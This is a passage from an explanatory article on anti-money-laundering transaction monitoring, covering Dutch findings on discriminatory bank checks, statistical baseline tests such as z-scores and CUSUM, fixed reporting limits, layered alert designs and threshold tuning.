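Several Dutch public bodies have looked for unequal treatment by banks. The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2026), which audits the government, found signs of discrimination in the country's approach to money laundering. Its full report, *Gevolgen groot, opbrengsten onbekend* (roughly, "large consequences, unknown results"), examined reports of unusual transactions that eight banks filed in 2023. The auditors checked the surnames in 217 of the reports filed on suspicion of laundering, and 61.8% concerned someone with a foreign-sounding name. They considered this out of proportion to the number of people in the country with a migration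 background.

That figure shows a disparity, but not its cause. Banks have to apply sanctions and a list of high-risk countries, and some crimes, such as labour exploitation, may involve more migrants. The auditors thought these factors would explain part of the excess but could not establish that they explained all of it. They did not examine the banks, so they did not know what criteria the banks used. Staff had also reviewed these cases and decided to report them, so the disparity could come from the software, the staff or both.

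The auditors' interviews show more clearly how a wrong expectation affects customers. Mosques and migrant churches described more frequent and more intrusive checks than Catholic and Protestant churches did. Cash may explain part of the difference, since the Catholic and Protestant churches have largely moved away from cash collections. But banks also asked mosques about payments that had no evident link to cash or to foreign countries, and mosques complained that banks kept asking the same questions about Ramadan collections. According to a government memo in the report, one bank told a mosque that it could not possibly raise so much money after a prayer. The mosque's board invited the bank to come and watch, but the bank declined, and the mosque ended up keeping the cash on its premises, at risk of theft.

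Banks do not always check businesses that handle a lot of cash. The auditors spoke to 149 owners of hospitality businesses, a sector they chose because its large cash flows raise the risk of money laundering. Of these owners, 70% had no experience of checks by their bank, and most of the others had only had to answer a request for information.

In a more direct case, the Netherlands' human rights institute found in July 2024 that ING, a large Dutch bank, had discriminated by authorising extra checks on two clients because of their foreign surnames, according to DutchNews.nl (2025). One of them had transferred just €100. A bank can prevent this by keeping names out of its selection rules, but that won't remove indirect discrimination, because foreign transfers and cash gifts are more common in some communities than in others.

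Better groups would help. A group of mosques would make Ramadan collections look normal, but the bank would have to sort its customers by religion. A group of organisations that hold cash collections would make them look almost as normal without that sorting. The bank can also record an explanation once it has accepted it, so that next year's collection becomes part of the mosque's baseline. And it can check whether people with foreign-sounding names are over-represented in its own alerts, as the auditors did for the reports.

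A lawful customer and a criminal who are equally far from their peers get the same score, so the bank can tell them apart only by their explanations and may excuse a launderer who has a good story. The auditors accepted that a bank may treat groups differently if its checks are based on risk and are shown to work. They found that nobody knows whether the Dutch checks work, so in their view a necessary part of the justification for treating groups differently is missing.

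### How banks and supervisors replied

ING apologised in May 2025. According to DutchNews.nl, its checks had failed to allow for customs such as paying in cash at religious festivals. Some banks have set up specialist helpdesks for religious organisations, and several of the umbrella bodies the Court of Audit interviewed saw this as an improvement. Banks had also told mosque boards that they would like to serve mosques but that the law stood in the way.

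The ministers of finance and justice agreed with the auditors that the Dutch approach had not worked well in recent years. They called discrimination unacceptable and pointed to measures already under way, but their reply did not explain the surname figures.

De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the central bank and supervisor, has acknowledged that it contributed to the risk aversion that led banks to check customers excessively. An earlier DNB examination had found that banks' anti-discrimination policies dealt mainly with their own staff rather than customers. DNB told the auditors that its 2025 follow-up showed banks taking steps to counter discrimination. DNB's *Integrity Supervision in Focus* (2026) also discusses the follow-up.

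The country's financial markets authority (AFM) then studied five banks. *Combating Discrimination by Banks* (2026) asks banks to assess themselves against five expectations, including that they have ways of detecting discrimination and actively collect signs of it. Detection is the most useful of these for a monitoring system, since a bank can't tell whether its peer groups are causing discrimination unless it compares how its alerts fall on different groups of customers.

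### The privacy objection

A system that treated all groups fairly would still have to analyse the payments of everyone in a group, nearly all of them innocent, to set that group's standard. Privacy First argues that this amounts to continuous surveillance of law-abiding people by private companies. It wants to ban banks and public authorities from using any automated risk profiling to fight crime. In support, it cites a June 2026 Amnesty International report that called for a ban on risk profiling systems that identify potential offenders, and a Dutch state commission's advice in May that the government should stop using data-driven profiling to detect fraud and crime.

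Investigating unusual customers intrudes further on their privacy. A respondent to a Dutch finance ministry survey said a bank had questioned his Russian wife about her "relationship" with a supermarket and asked whether she could prove she had been buying groceries. A bank that wants to treat unusual customers fairly has to learn why they are unusual, which means asking for more personal information.

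A ban would be hard to reconcile with the duty to monitor. A bank with millions of customers can't check their payments by hand, so it would have to use uniform limits, if the ban allowed even those to run automatically. Privacy First also makes a less drastic proposal, to monitor low-risk customers less and concentrate on high-risk groups. That would spare most people, but the bank would still have to sort its customers, and any mistake in defining the high-risk groups would do more harm to the people in them. The Dutch Council of State, which advises the government on legislation, said in August 2026 that it was unclear who would monitor compliance with the new EU rules' ban on discrimination.

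Banks can reduce the intrusion and still compare customers with their peers. To score the eight cafés, a bank needs only one monthly total for each. It doesn't have to look at the names of the cafés' customers or the descriptions on their payments unless an alert gives it a reason to.

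## Testing activity against the customer's own history

Comparison with peers shows what is normal for cafés in general, but one café may differ from the others for good reasons and still behave consistently from month to month. The bank calculates a historical baseline from the account's own past activity. Tests that use a historical baseline range from a single division to machine learning.

### Ratio to a trailing average

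The simplest test divides recent activity by the average of an earlier period:

ratio = this month's total ÷ mean of the previous 12 months' totals

If a café that averages $18,000 in cash deposits a month deposits $45,000 in one month, the ratio of that month to its average is 2.5, which an investigator can understand without knowing statistics. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at OCBC, a bank in Singapore, for finding money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to pass on stolen money. The system's inputs include ratios that compare the last 7 days of activity with a 180-day baseline. Comparing periods of different lengths requires a common scale, such as a daily average. The café averages about $600 a day, so a week with $12,600 in deposits, or $1,800 a day, has a ratio of 3.

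The average should exclude the activity being tested. If the 180 days include the last 7, a sudden rise also raises the average it is compared with, and the ratio can't exceed about 26 even if the account had no earlier activity. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (Nahimana and Gaba, 2026) avoids this by scoring each new transaction using only the account's earlier ones.

A ratio doesn't reflect how much a customer's activity normally varies from month to month. It is unusual for a pensioner's income to double, but a freelancer's may double every spring. Ratios are also unreliable when past activity is close to zero. An account that averages $20 a month reaches a ratio of 10 with a single $200 payment, and an account with no past activity has no ratio. Zhang and colleagues record such a ratio as missing, which avoids a division by zero, but the bank still needs a separate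 rule for dormant accounts that suddenly become busy. Nahimana and Gaba list this among the laundering patterns of particular concern in mobile money.

### Standard deviations, and three customers who deposit cash

The next test allows for variation by dividing by the standard deviation of the customer's own months:

z-score = (this month's total − mean of past months) ÷ standard deviation of past months

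*An Autonomous AI Security Agent for Banking* (2026) also applies the usual cut-off of three to transfer size, with separate checks on rapid payments, new counterparties and the cash deposited over seven days.

Suppose a bank can either apply a uniform limit of $10,000 a month to cash deposits or set each customer's limit at the mean plus three standard deviations of their own past monthly deposits. The three customers in this example are made up.

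| Customer | Mean | Standard deviation | Ordinary month under the uniform limit | Individual limit | Room above the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | $300 | $150 | No alert | $750 | $450 |
| Café | $18,000 | $3,000 | Alert | $27,000 | $9,000 |
| Wholesaler | $120,000 | $20,000 | Alert | $180,000 | $60,000 |

The uniform limit flags the café and the wholesaler month after month for doing ordinary business, but raises no alert when the student suddenly deposits $6,000. The individual limits flag the student's $6,000, which is 38 standard deviations above the student's mean, and don't flag the two businesses in ordinary months.

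Now the wholesaler agrees to deposit $50,000 of a drug dealer's cash along with an average month's takings. The total of $170,000 is only 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the individual limit raises no alert. The uniform limit does, but it raised the same alert in each of the previous two months, so the investigator has no reason to treat this one differently.

Under an individual limit, the criminal cash a customer can add to an average month is three times that customer's standard deviation. To hide $60,000 a month, a criminal needs 134 students, seven cafés or one wholesaler. Erratic customers can add more than steady ones of the same size, so a second wholesaler with the same mean and a standard deviation of $40,000 could add $120,000. The student's limit is the loosest of the three in proportion to its mean, but the $450 it allows is of little use to a criminal with $60,000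 to hide.

A customer can deliberately raise the limit using only legitimate money. If the first wholesaler holds back some cash every other month and deposits it the next, so that the monthly totals alternate between $90,000 and $150,000, the mean stays at $120,000 but the limit rises to about $214,000.

The same thing happens in more elaborate systems. *PANTHER* (2025) describes a model that learns from sequences of payments to predict each user's next one. It divides each departure from the prediction by the user's own spread, to reduce false alarms for people whose payments naturally vary. When the scores were used to find merchants involved in fraud, 76% of the merchants flagged as high-risk were correctly flagged, compared with 50% for the earlier method. But dividing by the user's spread also makes a thief harder to detect when the card belongs to someone with varied habits.

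A bank could use a lower cut-off for its largest customers. At two standard deviations, the wholesaler's limit would be $160,000, so the $170,000 month would raise an alert, but honest wholesalers would also trigger more alerts.

### Why payment data break the bell-curve assumption

The cut-off of three standard deviations comes from the normal distribution, or bell curve, in which values cluster around the mean and thin out equally on both sides. In such data, about 1 observation in 370 lies more than three standard deviations from the mean, according to Statistics By Jim. Half of those are on the high side, so a customer whose behavior hasn't changed would trigger an alert for high activity about once in 740 months.

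Payment amounts rarely follow a normal distribution. Most are small, a few are very large, and none can be less than zero. In an exponential distribution, a simple example of this shape, about 1 value in 55 lies more than three standard deviations above the mean. A bank that set its alert limit there and expected the normal distribution's 1 in 740 would get about 13 times as many alerts.

A long tail in a customer's history can also hide suspicious payments. Suppose an illustrator receives $1,000 in each of eleven months and $13,000 in the month when a publisher pays for a book. The one large month raises the mean to $2,000 and the standard deviation to about $3,460, so a limit three standard deviations above the mean is about $12,400. An unexplained $10,000 from a stranger will not raise an alert the next year, even though another $13,000 from the same publisher will.

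The bank can reduce the effect of unusually large monthly totals by taking the logarithm of each total before calculating the score. A rise from $1,000 to $10,000 then counts the same as one from $10,000 to $100,000. Zero has no logarithm, so the bank has to treat months with no deposits separately. It could instead use the median-based formula from the peer score, but eleven identical months would leave the illustrator's score undefined.

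### Percentile of past activity

A percentile test makes no assumption about shape. It counts how many past months were lower than the current one:

percentile = past months below this month's total ÷ all past months × 100

The bank might raise an alert when a customer's monthly total is above the 95th percentile of that customer's past monthly totals. With only 12 past months, that means any month higher than all 12. If nothing about the customer has changed, each of the 13 months is equally likely to be the highest, so an innocent customer sets off an alert about once in 13 months, which is too often for a bank with millions of accounts. The test suits individual payments better than monthly totals, because an account with 1,000 past payments has enough data to estimate where the top 1% begins.

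Percentiles also don't show how far activity departs from the customer's history. If the café's highest past month was $24,000, then $25,000 and $250,000 are both at the 100th percentile. A bank that ranks its alerts by urgency therefore also has to look at the amount.

### Small changes that persist

All three tests look at one period at a time, so they miss a customer who exceeds the mean by a moderate amount every month. A cumulative sum, usually shortened to CUSUM, adds up the excess:

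running total = previous running total + this month's total − mean − allowance, or zero if the result is negative

The bank raises an alert when the running total passes a decision limit. According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024), the allowance is often half a standard deviation and the decision limit is commonly four standard deviations. For the wholesaler, that gives an allowance of $10,000 and a decision limit of $80,000. In the table below, the dealer's $50,000 arrives every month from the third month on.

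| Month | Honest cash | Criminal cash | Total | z-score | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $112,000 | $0 | $112,000 | −0.4 | $0 |
| 2 | $127,000 | $0 | $127,000 | 0.35 | $0 |
| 3 | $110,000 | $50,000 | $160,000 | 2.0 | $30,000 |
| 4 | $125,000 | $50,000 | $175,000 | 2.75 | $75,000 |
| 5 | $118,000 | $50,000 | $168,000 | 2.4 | $113,000 |

No single month reaches three standard deviations, but the running total passes $80,000 in month 5, after $150,000 of criminal cash. In a year without criminal cash, the allowance keeps bringing the total back towards zero, but after a lasting rise in activity the total climbs until it reaches the limit.

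A launderer who adds less each month can avoid detection for longer. If the dealer adds $20,000 to each average month, the running total grows by $10,000 a month and passes the limit in the ninth month. An extra $10,000 a month only equals the allowance, so it may go unnoticed for years. The café's allowance is only $1,500. CUSUM greatly reduces the wholesaler's extra room but doesn't remove it, because the settings still depend on the customer's standard deviation.

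Bourazas (2026) says in *Statistical Process Control*, a set of university lectures, that the best allowance is half the change the user wants to find. With a smaller allowance, the bank would find small changes sooner and large ones later. The bank should also keep the single-month test, because one month of $200,000 would exceed the wholesaler's individual limit but bring the running total only to $70,000.

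A second running total can add up shortfalls below the mean, which would reveal that a shop has stopped selling or a salary has stopped arriving. Neither total can distinguish a criminal change from a legitimate one. A café's total will exceed the decision limit whether the extra money comes from customers on a new terrace or from a drug dealer.

### Window, season, minimum history and minimum amount

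Each of these tests depends on how much history the bank includes. A short window reflects the customer's current circumstances, but one unusual month can distort it. A long window is steadier but may describe a business that has since changed. Zhang and colleagues avoid choosing a single window by calculating the same figures over 7, 30, 90 and 180 days. Nahimana and Gaba use 1 hour, 24 hours and 7 days, because a mobile money account can receive and pass on criminal funds within an hour.

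*Breakpoint based online anomaly detection* (Krönert, Hattab and Celisse, 2024) argues against any window of fixed length because customers and systems don't change on a schedule. Its method looks for breakpoints, moments when behaviour shifts to a new level, and compares new activity only with the period since the last one. It can misjudge activity for a while when it detects a breakpoint late. In a bank, the breakpoint may also be the day the laundering began, so someone should investigate it before the software accepts the new level.

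A seasonal customer's activity needs to be compared with what is normal for the season. *Descriptive Statistics-Based Methods for Outlier Detection in Time Series* gives the example of 75°F, which is unremarkable over a whole year but clearly strange in January. The textbook remedy is to calculate a separate z-score for each season. However, a bank with three years of records has only three Decembers for each shop, so it may do better to use the seasonal pattern of similar shops. If toy shops typically take in 2.5 times their monthly average in December, the bank can divide each shop's December total by 2.5 before testing it. The relevant seasons vary by place. For Rwanda, Nahimana and Gaba mention farming cycles, remittance seasons and public holidays.

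Many customers have no regular pattern. *FraudBuster*, by Carminati, Baggio and colleagues, examined real customers of a national banking group who made at least one transfer a month. Over four months, about 56% showed no measurable rhythm and 32% showed a monthly one. The researchers then simulated malware that repeatedly steals small sums from a victim's account. Their system compared each monthly customer's transfers with that customer's average past month, and checked totals and counts for all customers. It detected 60% more of the defrauded customers than existing methods. The paper also found that short records lead to mistakes, because a few coincidences can look like a monthly habit.

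Requiring a minimum history keeps the bank from relying on a poor estimate. With six months of bell-shaped data, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 30%, so the café's limit could easily be $24,000 or $30,000 instead of $27,000. With 24 months, the error is about 15%. But a long minimum leaves new accounts untested. A six-month minimum would have skipped the month when large payments began at Santander's Customer A. During the waiting period, the bank can use the declared figure or blend the account's short history with its peers'.

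A minimum amount prevents trivial alerts. The student's limit is $750, so $800 of birthday money would raise an alert. The bank might ignore any month in which the student deposits less than $3,000 in total. The minimum should apply to totals, not single payments. The FFIEC describes reports that flag cash transactions of around $3,000 each that add up to $30,000 over 15 days, and a minimum on each payment could exclude those transactions.

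### Learned anomaly scores

Each formula above tests one figure, so it can miss an unusual combination of figures that are each within their limits. For example, a launderer may receive a moderate sum from several new senders at night and pass it on within the hour. Machine-learning methods can score many figures together.

An isolation forest does this without any examples of crime. The software describes each transaction by several figures, such as its amount, its hour and its ratio to the account's average. It picks one of these figures at random, splits the transactions at a random value, and repeats this within each part until it has separated the transactions from one another. It builds hundreds of such trees from random samples. An odd transaction usually ends up alone after a few splits, while a typical one needs many:

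anomaly score = 2^(−average number of splits ÷ expected number of splits)

For samples of 256 transactions, the expected number of splits is about 10. A transaction that needs 10 splits scores 0.5, and one that needs only 4 scores about 0.76. *MPOCryptoML* (2025) notes that the method assumes anomalies are few and different. Money laundering is rare, but launderers try hard to make their transactions look normal, so the second assumption may not hold.

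Nahimana and Gaba tested isolation forests and several other methods on SAML-D, a synthetic dataset of 9.5 million transactions, about 0.1% of them laundering. They trained on the earliest transactions and tested on the latest 1.43 million, which included about 1,697 laundering transactions. The other methods included the local outlier factor, which flags transactions that have fewer similar transactions around them than their neighbours do, and an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and rebuild normal transactions and rebuilds unusual ones poorly. They also tested LightGBM, which learns from labelled examples of laundering by building many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Their published rates give the following results.

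| Method | Learns from known laundering? | Alerts | Laundering transactions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | No | About 128 | 1 |
| Local outlier factor | No | About 154 | 24 |
| Autoencoder | No | About 161 | 43 |
| LightGBM | Yes | 72 | 64 |
| Fixed rules on amounts and cross-border payments | No | 152,464 | 525 |

The isolation forest was almost useless at this number of alerts. LightGBM's alerts were nearly always right, but at this strict setting it missed 96% of the laundering. However, the 5% of transactions it scored highest contained 34% of the laundering, whereas the fixed rules flagged 11% of transactions to find 31%. Jensen and Iosifidis had already found some evidence that methods trained on known cases do better, although the studies were too few and too different to settle the question.

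In the same experiment, Nahimana and Gaba removed the measures of each account's recent activity, such as rolling totals and the number of counterparties. LightGBM then found 2.3% of the laundering, down from 3.8%, at about the same accuracy. The transactions were simulated, so the differences between methods are more informative than the percentages.

OCBC's results come from live alerts. Its system also uses LightGBM, with 280 inputs for each customer and labels from police seizure orders and past investigations. In its first month, the system raised 302 alerts, compared with 211 a month under the bank's old rules, and analysts confirmed 89% of them as mules, up from 61%. Confirmed mules therefore rose from about 129 to 269 a month. The old rules tested single figures such as the number of new payees, so the gain probably comes from combining inputs and learning from known mules as well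 as from comparing each customer with their own past.

*PersonaAgent* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adds histories to four fraud models at the payment network Visa. The system summarizes each card's last 12 months, keeps records on groups of merchants and places, and refreshes all of this weekly. A small additional model uses this information to adjust the original score, using records for a broader group when a merchant is new. In live use, Visa's main business measure improved by 9% to 14%. Visa keeps the definition of that measure secret. The gain also includes the effect of the merchant and location records, so it doesn't show what card histories contribute alone.

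### Unusual is not the same as criminal

Like a peer score, a historical test measures only how unusual activity is, and Bolton and Hand warned that statistical analysis alone can seldom establish fraud. The student's $6,000 may come from selling a car, and the wholesaler's $170,000 looks like a month of strong sales.

Researchers sometimes test whether a method finds unusual payments without testing whether it finds crime. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Anomaly Detection in Banking Transactions* (2026) tested an isolation forest on 10,000 transactions, 500 of which the researchers had labelled as anomalies because of their deliberately extreme values. A high score on that test shows only that the method finds extreme values, which it was built to do. *Advanced fraud detection using machine learning models* (2025) compared an isolation forest with another method that doesn't use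 labels, found similar detection rates, and treated the agreement as validation. But two methods that look for unusual payments can agree on which payments are unusual and both be wrong about which are criminal.

In *AMLgentex* (2025), a simulation with 100,000 accounts, 1,850 accounts launder money and also make normal payments. The amount and number of their transactions overlap with those of other accounts, so these measures help to tell the two groups apart but are not enough on their own. Similarly, 63% of the laundering that Nahimana and Gaba's model missed was in payments between 1,000 and 10,000 currency units, where neither the size nor the timing stood out.

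### Crime from the first day

An account used for crime from the start has no legitimate history to test against. Bolton and Hand distinguish two kinds of telephone fraud. In superimposed fraud, a criminal makes calls on an honest subscriber's line, and a historical test can find them by comparison with the subscriber's legitimate calls. In subscription fraud, the criminal opens the line, often with false details, and every call is fraudulent, including those used to set the baseline.

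Suppose a nail bar opens to launder money. Each month from the start, it deposits about $8,000 of real takings and $10,000 of criminal cash, so its historical mean is $18,000. The owner decides how much criminal cash to add, so the totals can be steadier than an honest shop's, with a standard deviation of perhaps $1,000. No month comes near the limit of $21,000. If the criminal cash stopped, deposits would fall to about $8,000, ten standard deviations below the mean, and a test for low activity would flag that month.

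If a customer has laundered money since opening the account, a longer history only makes the laundering look more normal. The bank has to compare the account with something the criminal did not produce. For a nail bar, that could be the deposits of other nail bars. The customer's declared turnover is less useful, because a careful launderer will have declared a figure that matches the deposits. The bank can detect other signs without a baseline, such as a large deposit that leaves the account immediately.

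Mules pose a similar problem because, according to Zhang and colleagues, their accounts often look legitimate in the early months. The three most influential inputs in OCBC's model were the customer's age, the number of accounts opened and the time since the latest opening. None of these compares the customer's payments with earlier ones. Older customers scored as riskier, possibly because criminals find them easier to recruit. The bank excludes gender and ethnicity from the model but keeps age and country of domicile, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge could lead to indirect discrimination and need regular review.

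## Where fixed limits are needed and how to combine them with baselines

A criminal who controls an account from its first day can shape its history, but can't change a uniform limit set by the government or the bank. When activity crosses a uniform limit, the bank may have to send a report, an investigator may review the activity, or the bank may block the payment. These three uses are easy to confuse, partly because $10,000 is often the limit for both reports and reviews in the United States.

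### Limits that trigger a report

A US bank must report every cash deposit, withdrawal, exchange or other payment of more than $10,000. The rule (eCFR, *Filing obligations for reports of transactions in currency*) applies to all financial institutions except casinos, which have their own version. A report does not stop the transaction or imply wrongdoing. Banks must also add up a person's cash transactions over the day, so two deposits of $6,000 count as one of $12,000.

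In *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, studied how well this limit works. The Treasury set it at $10,000 in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. With adjustment, it would have been about $72,880 by 2023. Institutions filed about 167 million reports in the ten fiscal years to 2023, and law enforcement agencies opened about 5.4% of them through FinCEN's search portal. Where the reports gave an industry, the most common were food shops, restaurants and bars, and petrol stations. Investigators opened reports on these businesses less often than average.

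Unopened reports may still be useful, because investigators mainly search them for people they already suspect. In GAO's survey, an estimated 91% of agencies called the reports important to investigations or prosecutions, but 64% could have worked about as efficiently with suspicious activity reports instead. The government probably collects far more cash reports than it needs. An inflation-adjusted limit would have cut the number by at least 90% in every year since 2014.

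Congress and the Treasury are both considering a higher limit. A House bill would raise it to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki, told lawmakers in July that senior Treasury officials were discussing the limits (Roland, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*, 2026). In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the department was working on increases that depend on how long a bank has known the customer (PYMNTS, *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*, 2026). A café that had banked at the same branch for ten years might then have a higher limit than one that opened last month. The limit would no longer be uniform, and it would favour launderers who have kept an account open for a long time.

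FinCEN has lowered the cash reporting limit along part of the Mexican border. *Geographic Targeting Order Imposing Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements* (2026), dated 2 September, covers money services businesses in listed zip codes in five Texas counties and three New Mexico counties. Until 1 March 2027, they must report within 30 days any cash transaction from $1,000 to $10,000, in addition to filing the usual reports above $10,000. They must also record the customer's identity document number, even for regular customers whom the staff know well.

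There is some reason to concentrate on these businesses. According to GAO, agencies opened nearly 10% of money services businesses' recent cash reports in fiscal year 2023, compared with less than 3% of those from banks and similar institutions. But the order burdens small firms, and some have fought it in court. A federal appeals court upheld a temporary block on the border reporting rule, agreeing that the business that sued would probably suffer irreparable harm (Law360's *9th Circ. Backs Block On FinCEN Border Cash Reporting Reqs*). The September order exempts businesses with such injunctions while the injunctions last. It is also narrower than the previous version, which covered whole counties and parts of California and Arizona, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026).

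Customers can evade a lower limit too. FinCEN encourages businesses to file voluntary suspicious activity reports on customers who keep transactions below $1,000 to avoid the new requirement. A customer could also drive to a zip code that isn't on the list.

### Limits that trigger a review

A bank sets its own review limits, but FFIEC expects management to document them and explain why they suit the bank's risks. *Scalable Graph Learning for Anti-Money Laundering* (Weber, Pareja and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a US bank that pays a company in India to flag every transaction above $10,000. The company also flags near misses, such as a payment of $9,999 or five payments of $2,000 within 24 hours. An analyst then decides which of these to send to the bank's headquarters.

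Cash transactions just below the reporting limit matter because customers may split up larger sums to avoid a report, which is called structuring. FFIEC warns that a bank may find that its structuring filter responds only to daily cash transactions above $10,000. A customer who deposits $45,000 of drug money as $9,000 on each of five days would then trigger neither an alert nor a cash report, because each day's total is below the $10,000 reporting limit.

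The bank could add a filter for cash transactions between $7,000 and $10,000, one of the settings FFIEC lists. The filter would flag all five deposits, but it would also flag a restaurant that deposits $8,000 of takings every morning, and it would miss a customer who switched to deposits of $6,900. A baseline helps with both problems because the restaurant's deposits match its history, and $45,000 in a week is far above what most customers deposit, however they divide it.

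### Caps that block a payment

FedNow, the Federal Reserve's instant payment service, caps each customer transfer at $10 million. The cap was $1 million until 12 November 2025, according to Federal Reserve Financial Services' *Customer credit transfer and liquidity management transfer network limit increases* (2025). Banks can set lower limits for their own customers.

A cap on each payment doesn't limit the total, because a thief can send several payments. Banks also need limits on the total amount and number of payments over a period. Federal Reserve Financial Services' *FedNow® Service announces new risk mitigation features and $1 million transaction limit* describes a plan to let banks set these limits by customer segment from summer 2025. Segment limits are a compromise between one limit for everyone and a separate baseline for each customer. For example, a bank might set a high total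 for business customers and a low one for people who have just opened an account.

Some caps are defaults that customers can change. In Singapore, for example, Standard Chartered reduced its default transfer limit to S$5,000 to protect clients from fraud and scams. Such a cap protects customers only if raising it is harder than making a payment, because otherwise a thief who has stolen a customer's password could raise the cap at once.

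### What fixed limits do well and badly

A uniform limit works from the day an account opens. It also stays the same when the customer's behaviour changes, so the wholesaler can't raise it by making deposits more erratic. An auditor can test the limit with a single transaction just above it, and staff can explain it to a customer in one sentence.

A fixed limit takes longer to explain when a bank has to add transactions together. Banks that spoke to GAO interpreted the daily total for cash reports differently. One large bank recorded who was making any transaction of $500 or more, in case the person came back with more cash that day, while three others did so only above $10,000.

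Of the three kinds of limit, only a cap restricts how much a criminal can take. If an account has a daily cap of $5,000 and its owner notices a theft after three days, the thief can have taken at most $15,000. A review limit doesn't restrict the loss, because the money has usually left before an investigator looks. A cap fails if it doesn't cover every payment system. Nationwide's £1 million alert rule had this gap.

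The main weakness of uniform limits is that they ignore context, so businesses that handle a lot of cash cross them far more often than others. US law lets banks exempt some of these customers from cash reports, but large and regional banks told GAO that they seldom do so. Exempting a customer takes more time, costs more and carries more compliance risk than continuing to file the reports.

Uniform limits also encourage criminals to stay just below them. Most of the agencies that GAO interviewed said criminals know about the $10,000 reporting limit and change their behaviour to avoid it, and many said this makes them easier to detect in other ways. Institutions reported more than 900,000 instances of structuring in each fiscal year from 2019 to 2023. The limit helps detection in this way only if banks also monitor activity below it. A bank can make evasion harder by keeping its review limits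 secret, which the government can't do with a reporting limit.

### Three layers and five payments

A bank can use fixed limits for very small and very large amounts and leave the range between them to baselines. In this made-up design, the software adds up a customer's outgoing transfers over seven days, including the new one, and applies three layers in order:

1. **Minimum:** if the total is below $2,000, the payment goes through without an alert, even if it is unusual for the customer.
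2. **Baseline:** if the total is between $2,000 and $250,000, the software compares it with the customer's individual limit, which is three standard deviations above that customer's average week. New accounts get a limit based on their peers. If the total is above the limit, the payment goes through but an investigator reviews it.
3. **Ceiling:** if the total is above $250,000, the bank holds the payment until an investigator has reviewed it, even if it is normal for the customer.

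| Payment | Seven-day total | Individual limit | Layer that decides | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A student pays $900 for a bicycle | $900 | $600 | Minimum | No alert |
| In another week, the student sends a fifth payment of $450 | $2,250 | $600 | Baseline | Alert |
| A café pays its coffee roaster $2,500 | $7,500 | $9,000 | Baseline | No alert |
| A two-week-old online shop sends $14,000 abroad | $14,000 | $5,000, from its peers | Baseline | Alert |
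| A wholesaler pays a supplier $60,000 | $260,000 | $270,000 | Ceiling | Payment held for review |

The student's five payments trigger an alert because the minimum applies to the weekly total. The wholesaler's payment is within its individual limit, so a system using only baselines would have let it through.

This protection will occasionally delay the wholesaler and its payments. If the wholesaler's weekly totals follow a bell curve with an average of $180,000 and a standard deviation of $30,000, they will exceed the ceiling about one week in 100. A larger firm that sends $300,000 every week would always exceed it. The bank could give that firm a higher ceiling, with the same safeguards as for a change to its profile and a date for reviewing the decision. Bank staff should set the new ceiling themselves rather than let the software calculate it from the firm's payments.

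The design also has gaps. A customer who sends $1,900 every week stays below the minimum but moves almost $99,000 in a year, so the bank needs a second minimum over a longer period, such as 90 days. A café that has sent $8,000 a week to an accomplice since it opened passes all three layers unless the bank keeps comparing the café with its peers.

The bank has to generate mandatory cash reports separately from the three layers, because it must file them even when a deposit is normal for the customer.

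### A layered rule in Singapore

Singapore's major banks have used a simpler layered rule against scams since 15 October 2025. According to the Association of Banks in Singapore, the rule covers current and savings accounts with at least S$50,000. It applies when a payment, together with withdrawals over the past 24 hours, would take out more than half of the balance. The bank then holds or rejects that payment and later ones.

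Fintech News Singapore explains that customers have 24 hours to cancel a held payment before the bank releases it. Those in a hurry can verify it at a branch or cash machine, or by contacting the bank. Standing instructions and payments to recognised billing organisations are exempt. Customers can't opt out, according to OCBC's *Shared Responsibility Framework*.

The S$50,000 balance works as a minimum. The test for half the balance adapts to the size of the account without any history, so it protects a new account as well as an old one. But it isn't a baseline, because it doesn't depend on what the customer usually does. Someone who empties an account every few months to pay builders would trigger it each time.

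A patient thief could stay under the 50% limit by taking 49% of the remaining balance each day. Starting from S$200,000, this would leave about S$52,000 after two days. The rule would never apply, but the victim would have two days to notice the theft, whereas a thief who empties an account in minutes leaves no time to notice. The Association of Banks in Singapore (2025) says the 50% test applies to each account separately, so customers with several accounts at one bank have less protection than their total savings suggest.

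Delays to genuine payments have prompted letters of complaint to *The Straits Times*, a national newspaper, according to Fintech News Singapore. One letter questioned a hold on a transfer to the customer's own account elsewhere. The banks' association and the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the regulator, replied that scammers had been emptying accounts quickly and causing major losses, and that they were refining the rule. Because a mistaken hold can make a customer miss a payment deadline, while a mistaken alert takes up an investigator's time, a bank should set a higher limit for holding payments than for reviewing them. It should also give customers a quick way to get a genuine payment released.

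## Setting and testing alert thresholds

The thresholds in the examples so far, such as three standard deviations or a $250,000 ceiling, were only starting points. A bank has to check whether a threshold is in the right place by looking at activity on both sides of it, and move the threshold if necessary. This is called tuning. Banks usually review their whole set of rules once a year, according to *Optimizing rule-based transaction monitoring systems*, a paper from Deloitte's German firm.

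### One tuning cycle

As an example with invented figures, suppose a bank wants to tune the ratio test for cash deposits, which compares each month with the average of the previous 12. It starts with a peer group of 1,750 small cafés and calculates the ratio for every café in each month of the past year, which gives 21,000 café-months. On a bar chart, most of these cluster together, and the unusual ones form a long, thin tail. The bank first tries a threshold of 2.5, which would have raised 400 alerts in the year. Investigators then review random samples of café-months from above and below the threshold.

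| Ratio | Café-months | Reviewed | Suspicious | Estimated suspicious in the whole band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2.0 | 20,000 | 0 | Not known | Not known |
| 2.0 to 2.5 | 600 | 200 | 5 | 15 |
| 2.5 to 3.0 | 240 | 120 | 6 | 12 |
| Above 3.0 | 160 | 80 | 12 | 24 |

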